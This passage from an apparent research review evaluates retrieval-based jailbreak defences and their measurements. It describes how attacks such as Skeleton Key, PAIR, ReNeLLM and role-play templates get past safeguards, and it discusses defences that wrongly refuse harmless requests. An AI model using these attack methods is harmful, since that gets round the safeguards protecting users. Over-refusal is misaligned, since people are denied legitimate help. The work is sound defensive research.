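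Chen and colleagues argue that this does not noticeably affect ordinary answers, based on tests of programming, school mathematics and exam questions. Few of these questions sound dangerous, which was also true of the tests of In-Context Defense. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests that do sound dangerous, such as a question about legitimate sites for downloading copyright-free ebooks. The entries nearest to that question would probably be refusals of requests for pirated books. Retrieval picks out the refusals that look most applicable, whereas a fixed set would usually concern some other subject.

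Ordinary benchmarks, such as those for mathematics and programming, can miss this kind of harm. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, measured false refusals on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in all parts of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. With Self-Reminder, the model refused an average of 0.9% of questions across three benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming, but 20.6% of XSTest's harmless questions. With RPO, an optimised safety prompt, the figures were 0.2% and 28.3%. The model refused 12.2% of the XSTest questions even without a defence, so the two prompts added about 8 and 16 percentage points. Neither defence uses retrieved refusals, and a diffusion model may react differently from Llama or Qwen.

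*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It compared 11 defences on six open models and concluded that in-context examples usually balance safety and usability better than rule-based checks or the most cautious methods that have a model scrutinise the request first. However, the fixed refusal examples it tested did not have much effect on harmful requests either. With In-Context Defense, three of the six models accepted slightly or somewhat more of XSTest's plainly harmful prompts than without it. A defence that barely increases refusals will not cause many false ones, so the finding offers little reassurance about a method that selects its examples to have a stronger effect.

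The closest evidence on a library of refusals comes from a training experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different parts of WildJailbreak, mixed with general instruction data. For some versions, the WildJailbreak data contained only harmful requests with refusals. For others, it also included harmless requests that looked similar, with helpful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each version refused.

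| Safety data in training | XSTest | Harmless prompts in jailbreak form |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Plain harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 7.2 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 6.8 | 2.8 |

Plain harmful requests alone raised false refusals only a little. Jailbreaks alone led the model to refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, apparently because it had learned to refuse the style regardless of the request. Adding harmless lookalikes almost eliminated these false refusals.

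Showing a model four examples changes it far less than training it on tens of thousands, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect of Safety Context Retrieval. Its library still changes in the same way, starting with plain harmful requests and adding more and more jailbreaks, and never any harmless prompts. Users would be most likely to face false refusals when their harmless prompts share the form of a stored attack, such as an elaborate role-play or a request to fill in the missing parts of a document.

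Chen and colleagues could have stored harmless requests with helpful answers alongside harmful requests with refusals. WildJailbreak contains 50,050 harmless requests that resemble plain harmful ones, each with a helpful answer, and another 78,706 in jailbreak form. Class-RAG, a filter that also relies on retrieval, stores both safe and unsafe entries. In a defence that works through the prompt, however, a well-disguised harmful request might retrieve the harmless pairs, and the model would then see several examples of helpful compliance just before it answered. A simpler change would be to set a minimum similarity and add no examples when nothing in the library reaches it. In the toy example, a minimum of 0.5 would leave the harmless query alone and still catch the jailbreak. The developer would have to choose the minimum carefully, because it would also withhold the refusal examples from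 unfamiliar attacks, which match the library least.

### Someone has to notice the attack first

Step 2a assumes the new attack is already known, and the algorithm has no way to discover one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may struggle with highly novel attacks that the library does not represent well. Until a developer adds the right pairs, the system responds to a new jailbreak by retrieving the nearest examples it has, which at first are refusals of plain requests. These helped considerably against several older attacks, so they offer some protection in the meantime.

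Developers can look for new attacks in records of real conversations. WildJailbreak did this on a large scale, starting from two public collections of chats. The researchers kept the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then narrowed them to about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand, and GPT-4 then searched for more and found 5,688 distinct ones. A developer could run a similar search every week, but it would miss any attack that got past the moderation tool on both the prompt and the answer.

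The developer must also be able to reproduce the attack. The notation $a_i(p)$ represents the attack as a function that turns any request into a jailbreak, which suits a template. But with PAIR, the developer would have to run every round of the attack again for each new pair. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work in their experiments by taking the sample prompts for two of their three simulated new attacks from a benchmark other researchers had built.

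Prompts from real users are messier than either case. In the chat records, the average jailbreak combined about six tactics, so a developer who finds one may not be able to tell which attack it belongs to or which part of it to reuse with other requests. The developer could store the prompt unchanged, with a refusal, and rely on the search to match it to similar prompts, but the library would then have only one example of the new attack. In the retrieval study, it took 8 to 16 examples to reach accuracy near 100%.

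## Safety Context Retrieval: what the experiments show

Chen and colleagues measured how often attacks still worked against Safety Context Retrieval and what the defence cost to run.

### Models, attacks and judge

The experiments cover three small open models released in 2023 or 2024: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and version 0.2 of Mistral's Mistral-7B. The models always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so a repeated run should give nearly the same answers. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the HarmBench classifier classified each one as harmful or not.

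Chen and colleagues ran seven attacks, four of which they call common: GCG-T, PAIR, TAP and the in-context attack. TAP is related to PAIR and explores several rewrites of a prompt at once, dropping the weak ones. The in-context attack puts 50 made-up exchanges with a compliant assistant before the real request. The other three attacks, Skeleton Key, ReNeLLM and the Marathi translation attack, stand in for new attacks. For each of these three, they added 100 examples to the library and tested the system on 100 other prompts.

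The names "common" and "new" are a little misleading. According to the paper, only the plain harmful requests in the library protected against the common attacks. The results for "common" attacks therefore show how well the defence works against an attack that nobody has added yet, while the results for "new" attacks show how well it works after the library is updated.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three models.

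| Attack | Examples of it in the library | No defence | Self-Reminder | In-Context Defense | Safety Context Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | none | 34.9 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| In-context attack | none | 45.4 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| PAIR | none | 33.3 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| TAP | none | 29.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Translation | 100 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 100 | 53.4 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
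| ReNeLLM | 100 | 58.3 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

Safety Context Retrieval had the lowest average attack success rate for all seven attacks. Among the four attacks with no examples in the library, it did best against GCG-T. GCG-T only adds a string to the request, which stays readable, so the search probably finds refusals of very similar requests. PAIR rewrites the whole request, often as a story or a professional assignment, and retrieval cut its success rate by only about half.

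PAIR may also be a weaker attack here than elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had Mistral-7B write the prompts for PAIR and TAP and judge the attacks' progress, and a larger model would probably write better prompts. They do not report whether they ran the attacks against the defended system, where PAIR could have revised its prompts after each refusal, or reused prompts written for the undefended models.

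Updating the library worked well against ReNeLLM, but Skeleton Key still succeeded one time in five, even with 100 examples of it in the library.

The absence of successful translation attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the attack was weak to begin with and In-Context Defense had already reduced it to five successes, all on Llama. Zero successes in 100 prompts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

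### Large differences between models

The models vary widely around these averages. This table gives each model's attack success rate, in percent, without a defence and with Safety Context Retrieval.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | 18.0 → 0.5 | 36.8 → 1.8 | 50.0 → 5.2 |
| In-context attack | 34.5 → 0.5 | 32.8 → 14.0 | 69.0 → 7.8 |
| PAIR | 27.2 → 9.8 | 31.5 → 19.2 | 41.2 → 18.8 |
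| TAP | 19.2 → 3.0 | 25.2 → 11.5 | 45.0 → 15.8 |
| Translation | 25.0 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Skeleton Key | 52.0 → 10.2 | 42.9 → 32.6 | 65.3 → 18.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 39.0 → 0.0 | 61.0 → 15.0 | 75.0 → 14.0 |

The defence worked best on Llama, where it cut the average attack success rate over the seven attacks from 30.7% to 3.4%. With the defence, Mistral averaged 11.4% and Qwen 13.4%. Qwen was only slightly more vulnerable than Llama without it, at 34.5%, so the difference between the two lies mostly in how much the retrieved refusals changed each model's behaviour. Against PAIR, retrieved refusals protected Qwen barely better than fixed ones (19.2% against 20.2%).

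The defense did worst with Qwen under Skeleton Key, where about a third of the attempts still worked. The search is unlikely to be the cause, because 8 to 16 library entries were enough to find this jailbreak almost every time in the retrieval study, and here the library held 100. Qwen probably had four refusals of the same jailbreak in its prompt and complied anyway, so adding more Skeleton Key examples to the library would not fix the problem.

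The position of the retrieved refusals may play a part. In Chen and colleagues' sample conversation, the attacker first gets the model to agree to answer everything, then asks the harmful question in a later turn. If the refusals came before that agreement, the model's most recent behaviour would favour compliance. SafeEnd's results suggest that this order can matter a great deal, but Chen and colleagues don't show where they placed the refusals in a multi-turn conversation.

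Qwen's improvement is also uncertain. The Skeleton Key percentages match whole numbers out of 98, so two of the 100 prompts apparently dropped out. If so, successful attacks on Qwen fell from 42 to 32. With 98 prompts, a measured rate of 32.6% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 23% to 42%. The paper doesn't give results for individual prompts, which would narrow this range because the same prompts went to the system with and without the defence.

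The number of retrieved examples had only a small effect. Chen and colleagues tried two, three and four examples against Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, and the average attack success rate over both attacks and all three models fell from 18.5% to 17.6% to 16.2%. They conclude that more examples give more protection. Qwen did not follow this pattern under Skeleton Key. Its rate was 34.7% with two examples, 43.9% with three (slightly worse than with no defence) and 32.6% with four. A developer with limited computing power could reasonably use two examples.

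### How much of this comes from retrieval

Compared with no defence, Safety Context Retrieval adds example refusals to the prompt, with a safety instruction before them and a reminder after them. It also chooses the refusals to suit the query. Only this choice is retrieval, and no experiment in the paper isolates its effect.

The two baselines only partly answer the question. Self-Reminder has safety text but no examples, and its wording differs from that of Safety Context Retrieval. In-Context Defense uses the same example refusals for every query, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many they used or whether they put the same instruction and reminder around them. The system-prompt study by Wang and colleagues showed that a safety instruction can have a large effect without any examples.

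The obvious control would keep the wrapper text and give the model four refusals drawn at random from the library. Any gap between this control and the full system would measure the benefit of searching. The control would take little work to run, since the library and the prompts already exist.

Chen and colleagues also do not report how Safety Context Retrieval performs against Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM before the 100 examples are added. The experiments therefore do not isolate the effect of updates, which are the main reason to use this method. In-Context Defense, with no update, already reduced ReNeLLM's average success rate to 20.3%. If the original library would have reduced it to 15%, say, then the update achieved only the last 5 points. The retrieval study shows that the search finds the new entries, and another preliminary test shows that attack success falls as the number of examples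 in the prompt grows. Neither measures how much adding examples of an attack improves the same system's defense against it.

It is still likely that retrieval contributes something. Fixed refusals left Skeleton Key at about 40%, and the full system halved that.

### How far to trust the scores

The HarmBench classifier misses some successful attacks and counts some failed ones as successes, and these errors matter most when few attacks succeed. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges with human labels on 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave to GCG attacks. The human labels identified 48 successes. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of them and wrongly counted 6 other answers as successes, giving a success rate of 3.2%, compared with 4.6% from the human labels. So the true success rate of GCG-T against Safety Context Retrieval could be somewhat higher than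 the reported 2.5%.

An error of this size would not explain the fall from 34.9%. It could affect comparisons between defences if one of them produced more of the answers that the classifier misjudges, such as those that open with a caution and then partly comply.

The limit of 256 tokens raises the same concern. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, found that answer length can change the attack success rate by up to 30% when answers are scored by the older method of matching phrases. It therefore set a standard length of 512 tokens, twice what Chen and colleagues allowed. A shorter limit can cut off harmful material that comes late in an answer. The 256-token limit applied to the undefended models too, so it may have lowered all the scores without changing their order.

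A successful attack also doesn't have to produce a dangerous answer. One of the sample answers that Chen and colleagues print for GCG-T is a "fun and silly guide for kids" about a pretend breathalyser test. The rules in *HarmBench* count an answer as a success if it is a clear attempt at what was asked, even a poor one, because the aim is to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. The attack success rate is therefore best read as a measure of how often a model complies.

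The translation attack is harder to score because the classifier is instructed to count only answers that are in English or that English speakers could easily recognise as harmful. Chen and colleagues print their sample conversation in English translation, but they do not report whether they translated answers before scoring them. If the classifier was given answers in Marathi, it may have missed successful attacks in every row, including the undefended one.

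### Numbers that disagree

The paper gives two different results for the same test. In the main comparison, ReNeLLM succeeds 15.0% of the time against the defended Qwen and 14.0% against the defended Mistral. In the comparison of two, three and four examples, the rates with four, the standard setting, are 21.0% and 15.0%. The success rate against Llama is zero in both comparisons.

| ReNeLLM, four examples | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Average ASR (%) |
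|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| Comparison by number of examples | 0.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |

Random sampling probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the models always picked the most likely token. The two runs may have used different libraries or prompts, or someone may have copied a number wrongly. The conclusion holds whatever the cause, since 12.0% is still far below 58.3%. But a 6-point discrepancy on one model is larger than the reported gain from using four examples instead of two, so the smaller differences in these tables don't mean much.

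The paper also contains minor errors. Under Skeleton Key, In-Context Defense leaves Mistral at 41.2% in one table and 41.8% in another, and only 41.8% corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 98. The text also describes a fall in Llama's mathematics score from 82.3% to 80.2% as an improvement.

### What the defence costs

In presenting the method, Chen and colleagues call its overhead "negligible". Their own measurements, taken on the general-knowledge test MMLU, show otherwise.

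| Setting | GPU memory (GB) | Time searching (s) | Time answering (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.3 | 0 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Two examples | 59.3 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| Four examples | 59.5 | 13.3 | 68.1 | 81.4 |

With four examples, the run took 66% longer and needed almost twice the memory. Chen and colleagues mention the 13.3 seconds spent searching, but more of the extra time, 19.2 seconds, came from the answering model having more text to process. Elsewhere they more fairly describe the increase as manageable. They don't say how many questions were in the timed run, so these totals can't show how long a single user would wait.

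MMLU is also an unfavourable test for a defence that lengthens the prompt. Its multiple-choice questions can have very short answers, so processing the prompt takes up much of the time. Four extra examples would add proportionally less time to a conversation with long answers.

Most of the added memory goes to the embedding model, which takes up 29.0 GB, while the library's embeddings take up only about 0.7 GB at four bytes per number. The embedding model's seven billion parameters would need only about 14 GB at two bytes each, the precision that Chen and colleagues report for their models, so it may be possible to save memory without changing the method. A smaller embedding model would also help if it retrieved the right attacks, but the paper tries only this one. Another 29 GB would hardly matter to a company that serves a much larger answering model, or several models behind one search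 system.

Some defences add much more overhead. Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, which sends several altered copies of each prompt to the model, increased delay and energy use on Llama-3.1-8B by more than 400%. Their workload was different, so the comparison with 66% is rough.

### Ordinary ability and false refusals

Chen and colleagues claim that the defence does not harm ordinary use. The next table gives the scores they base this on, as percentages without and with the defence. HumanEval tests programming, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

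| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 → 57.3 | 82.3 → 80.2 | 62.6 → 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 78.7 | 82.9 → 79.8 | 70.7 → 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B | near zero | 45.8 → 47.4 | 56.5 → 56.8 |

The mathematics and general-knowledge scores moved by at most about 3 points. The programming scores are harder to accept as evidence. Qwen gained 11.6 points, which raised the average programming score from 64.4% to 68.0% even though Llama's score fell. Chen and colleagues attribute the changes to random variation, but Qwen's gain is large, and reading refusals is unlikely to make a model a better programmer. The wrapper may have changed the format of the answers so that more passed the automatic check, or shortened them so that fewer reached the 256-token limit, if that limit applied here too.

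These tests show that a model with the defence can still do ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for false refusals, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for.

Such a test is needed because a safety prompt's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another, as results for the two baselines show. Zhang and colleagues found that In-Context Defense raised the rate of full refusals on XSTest's harmless questions from 6.8% to 11.7% on a DeepSeek model and from 0.8% to 3.6% on Microsoft's Phi-3.5, but lowered it from 8.0% to 6.4% on Qwen2. Hazimeh and colleagues found that Self-Reminder raised false refusals on LLaDA-8B but barely changed them on Dream-7B, another diffusion model, which already refused 28% of the questions.

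Ability tests can also miss damage confined to one subject. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, In-Context Defense left Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score unchanged at 81%, but the model's accuracy on the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 53% to 36%. Mistral and Qwen2 did not show this drop. Chen and colleagues report an average over all of MMLU, which could hide a similar drop.

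A useful test would measure false refusals before and after the library fills with jailbreaks. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) did this for a defence that writes rules from the attacks it encounters. With no rules stored, the system refused no more of XSTest's harmless questions than the model did alone. After processing four families of attack, it refused 9.6% of them. Most of these refusals came from a classifier that mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. Because the system applies its rules only to prompts the classifier flags, harmless questions usually bypass the rules. Safety Context Retrieval has no such filter, so its result could be quite different.

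### Attacks that are new only to the library

The test prompts for the "new" attacks resemble the library examples very closely. The Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM test prompts come from the benchmark that Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built for a different kind of defence. They produced the training and test prompts by running the same attack code on different harmful requests. When an attack uses a fixed template, the search therefore only has to match prompts that share the template but contain different requests.

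Real attackers change their templates, especially after a developer blocks one. The benchmark therefore includes altered versions of each attack, but Chen and colleagues report no results on them. Their experiments show that 100 copies of a template help against further copies, but not whether they help against reworded versions.

The attacks were also public before the experiments began. Even the newest, Skeleton Key, came before Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, so the developers of these models could have included such prompts in safety training. If they did, a few examples might work by triggering behavior the model had already learned, and an entirely unfamiliar attack would be harder to stop.

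Chen and colleagues say that their method outperforms Rapid Response, which fine-tunes on a few examples of a new attack, but no table in their paper includes Rapid Response. They argue that Rapid Response protects only against the attacks it has trained on, whereas a library of plain refusals also helps against others. That is a reason to expect their method to do better on the common attacks, but it isn't a measurement, and it doesn't show which method does better after an update.

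Comparing the two papers doesn't give the answer either, because Peng and colleagues used a different judge and tested a system with a guard in front of the model. Their strongest method fine-tunes that guard and leaves the answering model unchanged. This also weakens one of Chen and colleagues' objections to fine-tuning, which is that a company with several models would have to retrain each one. A single guard can screen prompts for all of them.

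### Stated limitations and later work

Besides the difficulty with highly novel attacks, Chen and colleagues list three limitations. The search may pick unsuitable examples for complex or ambiguous prompts. A person has to check new entries, because the automatic refusals may be poor. The search also takes computing time, which could matter for a service with very heavy traffic.

The measured overhead supports the last of these, and the weaker results for PAIR are consistent with the search having trouble with attacks that lack a template. The list omits false refusals, attackers who know how the defence works, and the small size of all three models. Results differed so much between these models that it would be hard to guess how a large commercial one would do.

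The paper provides much of what someone would need to repeat the work, including the names of the models, the embedding model and the judge, and the wrapper text. It lacks some of the details that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists as the minimum for reproducing an evaluation, such as the translation system, here the one that produced the Marathi prompts. The list also includes whether a percentage counts single answers or requests with at least one success in several tries, but Chen and colleagues don't explain whether one success among the "several" ready-made suffixes they used for GCG-T was enough. They also don't give the number of test prompts for the common attacks, although the percentages fit 400, the number of text requests in *HarmBench*.

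Chen and colleagues posted the paper on 21 May 2025 and promised to release their code "upon publication". In January 2026 the preprint's public record still listed only that first version. They presented the work as a poster at three workshops of ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. No independent replication appears to have been published, so all the results for Safety Context Retrieval come from the people who designed it.

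Other researchers have since built defences on a similar idea. *SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) keeps one store of known attack patterns and another of rules that it refines after failing to detect an attack. It also generates harder variants of the attacks it knows and uses them to strengthen its memory. This directly addresses reworded attacks, which the experiments on Safety Context Retrieval did not test.

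## Retrieving attack templates to expose the hidden request: RePD

Safety Context Retrieval shows a model how to refuse prompts like the one it has received, whereas an earlier method, RePD (retrieval-based prompt decomposition), shows it how to take such a prompt apart. Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025) observe in *RePD* that most jailbreaks consist of a harmful question inside a template. Safety training already covers plainly stated harmful questions, so a model that recovers the question should refuse it.

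### Taking a prompt apart

RePD's library holds 72 jailbreak templates from jailbreakchat.com, a now-closed website for sharing them. It also has two entries for encodings, one for Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and one for translation into another language. A second list holds questions that can fill a template's slot.

When a prompt $\theta$ arrives, the system retrieves the template $\tau$ whose embedding is closest to that of the prompt:

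$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \text{sim}(\theta, \tau).$$

It then draws a random question $\mu$ from the second list and puts it in the slot to make a complete example jailbreak $F(\tau^*, \mu)$. The model receives the user's prompt and the example, along with how the example separates into $\tau^*$ and $\mu$. The instructions tell it to separate the user's prompt in the same way, state the request, and only then respond, refusing if the response would be harmful.

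Suppose the stored template reads "You are a lighthouse keeper in a story. A sailor asks you: [REQUEST]. Answer in character." The system fills the slot with "How do I boil an egg?" and shows the model how to separate the result into a lighthouse story and a question about eggs. The user has written "You are a ship's cook in a play. A passenger asks you: how do I tie a bowline? Answer in character." The model should begin its reply with "The request is: how do I tie a bowline?" If the passenger had asked for something harmful, the model would have stated that request plainly just before deciding whether to help.

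Unlike the pairs in Safety Context Retrieval, this example contains no refusal. Adding an attack also takes less work, because the developer stores one template and the system builds the examples. But someone first has to identify which part of a reported prompt is the template.

The paper's diagram shows CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, as the source of the embeddings. This is a strange choice for long prompts because the standard version of CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, while many shared jailbreaks run to hundreds of words. The search may therefore compare only their openings. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the search finds the right template.

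Even a perfect separation leaves the decision to the model. Let $s$ be the share of jailbreaks that the model separates correctly, $h_p$ its rate of compliance once it has stated the request, and $h_j$ its rate when separation fails. Then

$$\text{ASR} = s\,h_p + (1-s)\,h_j .$$

With the invented values $s = 0.9$, $h_p = 0.02$ and $h_j = 0.6$, the attack success rate is 7.8%. If the model complied with half of all plainly stated harmful requests, the rate would be 51%. RePD therefore suits models with good safety training. It would do little for a model like Ministral-8B, which answered more than half of the plain harmful requests in Hong and colleagues' tests.

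### A second model for the answer

In RePD, the whole jailbreak is still in the model's context when it answers, so the template can still influence the model even after it has stated the request. In RePD-M, the multi-agent version, one model extracts the question and a second model answers it. In the illustration, the second model would receive only the question about the bowline.

This should bring $h_p$ close to the model's compliance rate for plain requests. It can also discard parts of the request that the user wanted. For example, someone who wanted instructions for tying a knot in the voice of a ship's cook would get ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test whether answers still follow such style instructions.

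They tested both versions with questions from ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' prompts, and several kinds of attack. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP generate new jailbreaks, while the others use encodings or templates from the same website as the library. To score the replies, they first searched for stock refusal phrases, then had GPT-4 judge the rest. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Paraphrasing means GPT rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the model.

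| Model | Self-Reminder | Paraphrasing | RePD | RePD-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 97 | 63 | 33 | 8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93 | 52 | 22 | 7 |
| Vicuna-33B | 63 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81 | 39 | 23 | 2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38 | 18 | 5 | 1 |

RePD-M does better than RePD on all six models. Its average in the table is 4.0%, compared with 17.5% for RePD, a relative drop of 77%. The improvement is given as 24.3% in the paper's text, which is hard to reconcile with the table. RePD-M takes about 104% more time than RePD, as expected from running two models in turn.

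Adding a second model can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) compared one, two and three agents in AutoDefense, a system that judges finished answers. With more agents, AutoDefense missed fewer harmful answers but blocked more harmless ones. RePD-M reduced both kinds of error in Wang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because its second model answers a simpler question instead of adding another verdict.

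The table omits undefended models, so readers can't tell how much any of these defences helped. The baselines also look unusually weak. Self-Reminder let 81% of attacks through on Llama-2-7B here, but only about 1% on the same model in the 2024 study of Intention Analysis, a related defence discussed below. The two studies used different attacks and scoring, and the gap is large enough that RePD's rates are of little use for comparison with other studies.

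### What the search adds

Wang and colleagues also ran RePD without the library. In that version, the instructions tell the model to state the real question before responding but give no example. The next table compares the two versions, in percent.

| Model | ASR, no retrieval | ASR, retrieval | False refusals, no retrieval | False refusals, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 34 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
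| Vicuna-13B | 27 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 16 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 17 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 14 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the table, retrieval lowered the average attack success rate from 21.7% to 7.0%. The paper's text gives different figures for the same comparison, a fall from 54% to 31% for Vicuna and from 45% to 25% for Llama-2. None of these four numbers appears in the table, and averaging its rows could not produce them. The paper also reports two different rates for Vicuna-7B with RePD, 12% in this table and 33% in the main comparison. Retrieval helps in every version of the comparison, but the size of the reduction is unclear, ranging from a little over two fifths to about two thirds.

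The experiments on RePD also don't show that the retrieved template needs to be similar to the prompt. The version without retrieval has no worked example, and its instructions are worded differently. A fairer control would pick a template at random from the library and show the model how to separate it from the request. If that worked nearly as well, a developer could use one fixed example and drop the search. The experiments on Safety Context Retrieval lack the same control.

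Wang and colleagues' results do not support their claim that retrieval also lowers false refusals for Vicuna and Llama-2. In their table, the rate rose on three of the six models, stayed the same on two and fell on one. The claim better fits the five newer models they tested, since the rate fell on four of them, most clearly from 17% to 7% on Qwen-2-1.5B.

Most of these differences are tiny. The test used 200 harmless questions, so one percentage point is two questions.

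### Two hundred easy questions

GPT-4 wrote the 200 questions, following instructions to make each one a single sentence with a clear, legal purpose, on subjects such as geography and history. Such questions contain no attack template to separate from the request and little that sounds dangerous, so the false refusal rate of 1% to 5% on these six models is weak evidence that RePD rarely refuses harmless requests.

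Defences can refuse many more harmless questions when the questions are harder. On Llama-3-8B, Self-Reminder refused 4% of Wang and colleagues' questions and paraphrasing refused 12%. Xu and colleagues tested defences of the same names on XSTest's harmless questions and measured refusal rates of 22.0% and 33.2%. They used the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 8.0% without a defence. RePD's 5% on Llama-3-8B could rise in the same way. The retrieved example is a particular concern because, according to the paper's appendix, the question in its slot is itself harmful. Someone who asks about the capital of Peru therefore has that question placed beside a jailbreak and a harmful request.

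RePD might nevertheless do well on a difficult kind of harmless prompt, an innocent question inside jailbreak-style role-play. A model that extracts the question first can recognize that it is innocent. Testing this on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts in jailbreak form would be the most useful experiment to add, because it could show an advantage over storing refusals.

### Stating the request without a library

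Even without retrieval, RePD kept attack success on the larger Vicuna and Llama-2 models to around 15%. Other researchers have built whole defences on this step. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses no examples or search. It first asks the model to describe the essential intention of the query, with attention to safety and legality. A second call includes this exchange and asks for the final answer.

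Across five attacks, the average success rate fell from 79.0% to 2.85% on Vicuna-7B and from 23.5% to 0.03% on Llama-2-7B. The Vicuna result is more informative because, in the same tests, fixed refusal examples had already cut the rate to 0.20% on Llama-2 but only to 32.4% on Vicuna. For four of the five attacks, Zhang and colleagues scored replies only by looking for refusal phrases.

The defence made two of the eight models noticeably worse at answering ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's on general requests, Llama-3-8B's win rate dropped from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%. The other six models changed by less than 4 points in either direction.

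*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results from an outside test of Intention Analysis, which compared it with the paper's own defence, SENTINEL, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B. When the model stated the intention and answered in a single call, six attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time on average on Llama and 16.6% on Qwen. With two calls, the averages fell to 5.9% and 8.8%. The two-call version stopped nearly all GCG attacks, but AutoDAN, which hides the request in a long role-play, still succeeded 9.3% and 12.0% of the time.

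The reason is that the step meant to expose the jailbreak is an instruction, and some jailbreaks tell the model to disregard its instructions. In one case the model skipped the analysis and answered the request. In another it wrote harmful material when it was supposed to be describing the intention, then refused in the second call. A system that shows users only the second reply would have hidden that material from them, which is another reason to divide the work as RePD-M does.

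The order of the text in RePD's prompt may also give it some protection. RePD puts the user's prompt near the beginning and the instructions to separate it afterwards, whereas the single-call version of Intention Analysis ends with the user's text. SafeEnd's results suggest that safety text has more influence when it comes last, though nobody has compared the two orders for this task.

### Prompts with no template to find

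Wang and colleagues report that attacks absent from the library succeeded slightly more often than stored ones, but still less than 15% of the time. They attribute the low rate to the separation itself, with retrieval giving extra help against known templates. That explanation is reasonable, but they give little evidence for it. They do not identify the attacks they left out, and the figure can't cover the same tests as the main comparison. In that comparison, attacks on Vicuna-7B with RePD succeeded 33% of the time on average, which is impossible if each succeeded less than 15% of the time.

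Attacks absent from the library also vary widely. No stored template will match GCG's meaningless string, but the model can easily pick out the question beside it. The question is almost as easy to find in a new role-play story with a clear slot for it.

PAIR and TAP are harder to handle because they rewrite the request itself. Instead of asking how to tie a bowline, the prompt might ask for a scene in which an old sailor teaches his grandson the knot, step by step. This prompt has no slot that holds the original request. A model could accurately describe it as "write a scene about a sailor and his grandson", which would sound innocent even if the lesson were dangerous. To separate the request from the story, the model has to work out what the user wants, and an example of how to remove a template offers little guidance.

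Some attacks mix a harmful request with harmless ones, so the model cannot state a single "real question". *SAID* (2025) describes a defence for such prompts. The model lists the separate aims, then receives each one again with a short safety text in front. If it refuses any of them, the system rejects the whole prompt.

RePD examines one prompt at a time, but in other attacks the harmful purpose emerges only over several messages, each of which looks harmless. To catch these attacks, the intent analyser in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) reads the whole conversation.

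Encodings pose a different problem because the model has to decode the text before it can state the request. Wang and colleagues tested encodings, but the languages they called "less commonly encountered" were German, Swedish, French and Chinese, which all have plenty of text online. Rarer languages would be a harder test of separation, but the results would need careful scoring. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks in rarer languages had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% when scored by a language-model judge with a detailed scoring guide. RePD's added GPT-4 check should prevent the worst of this error.

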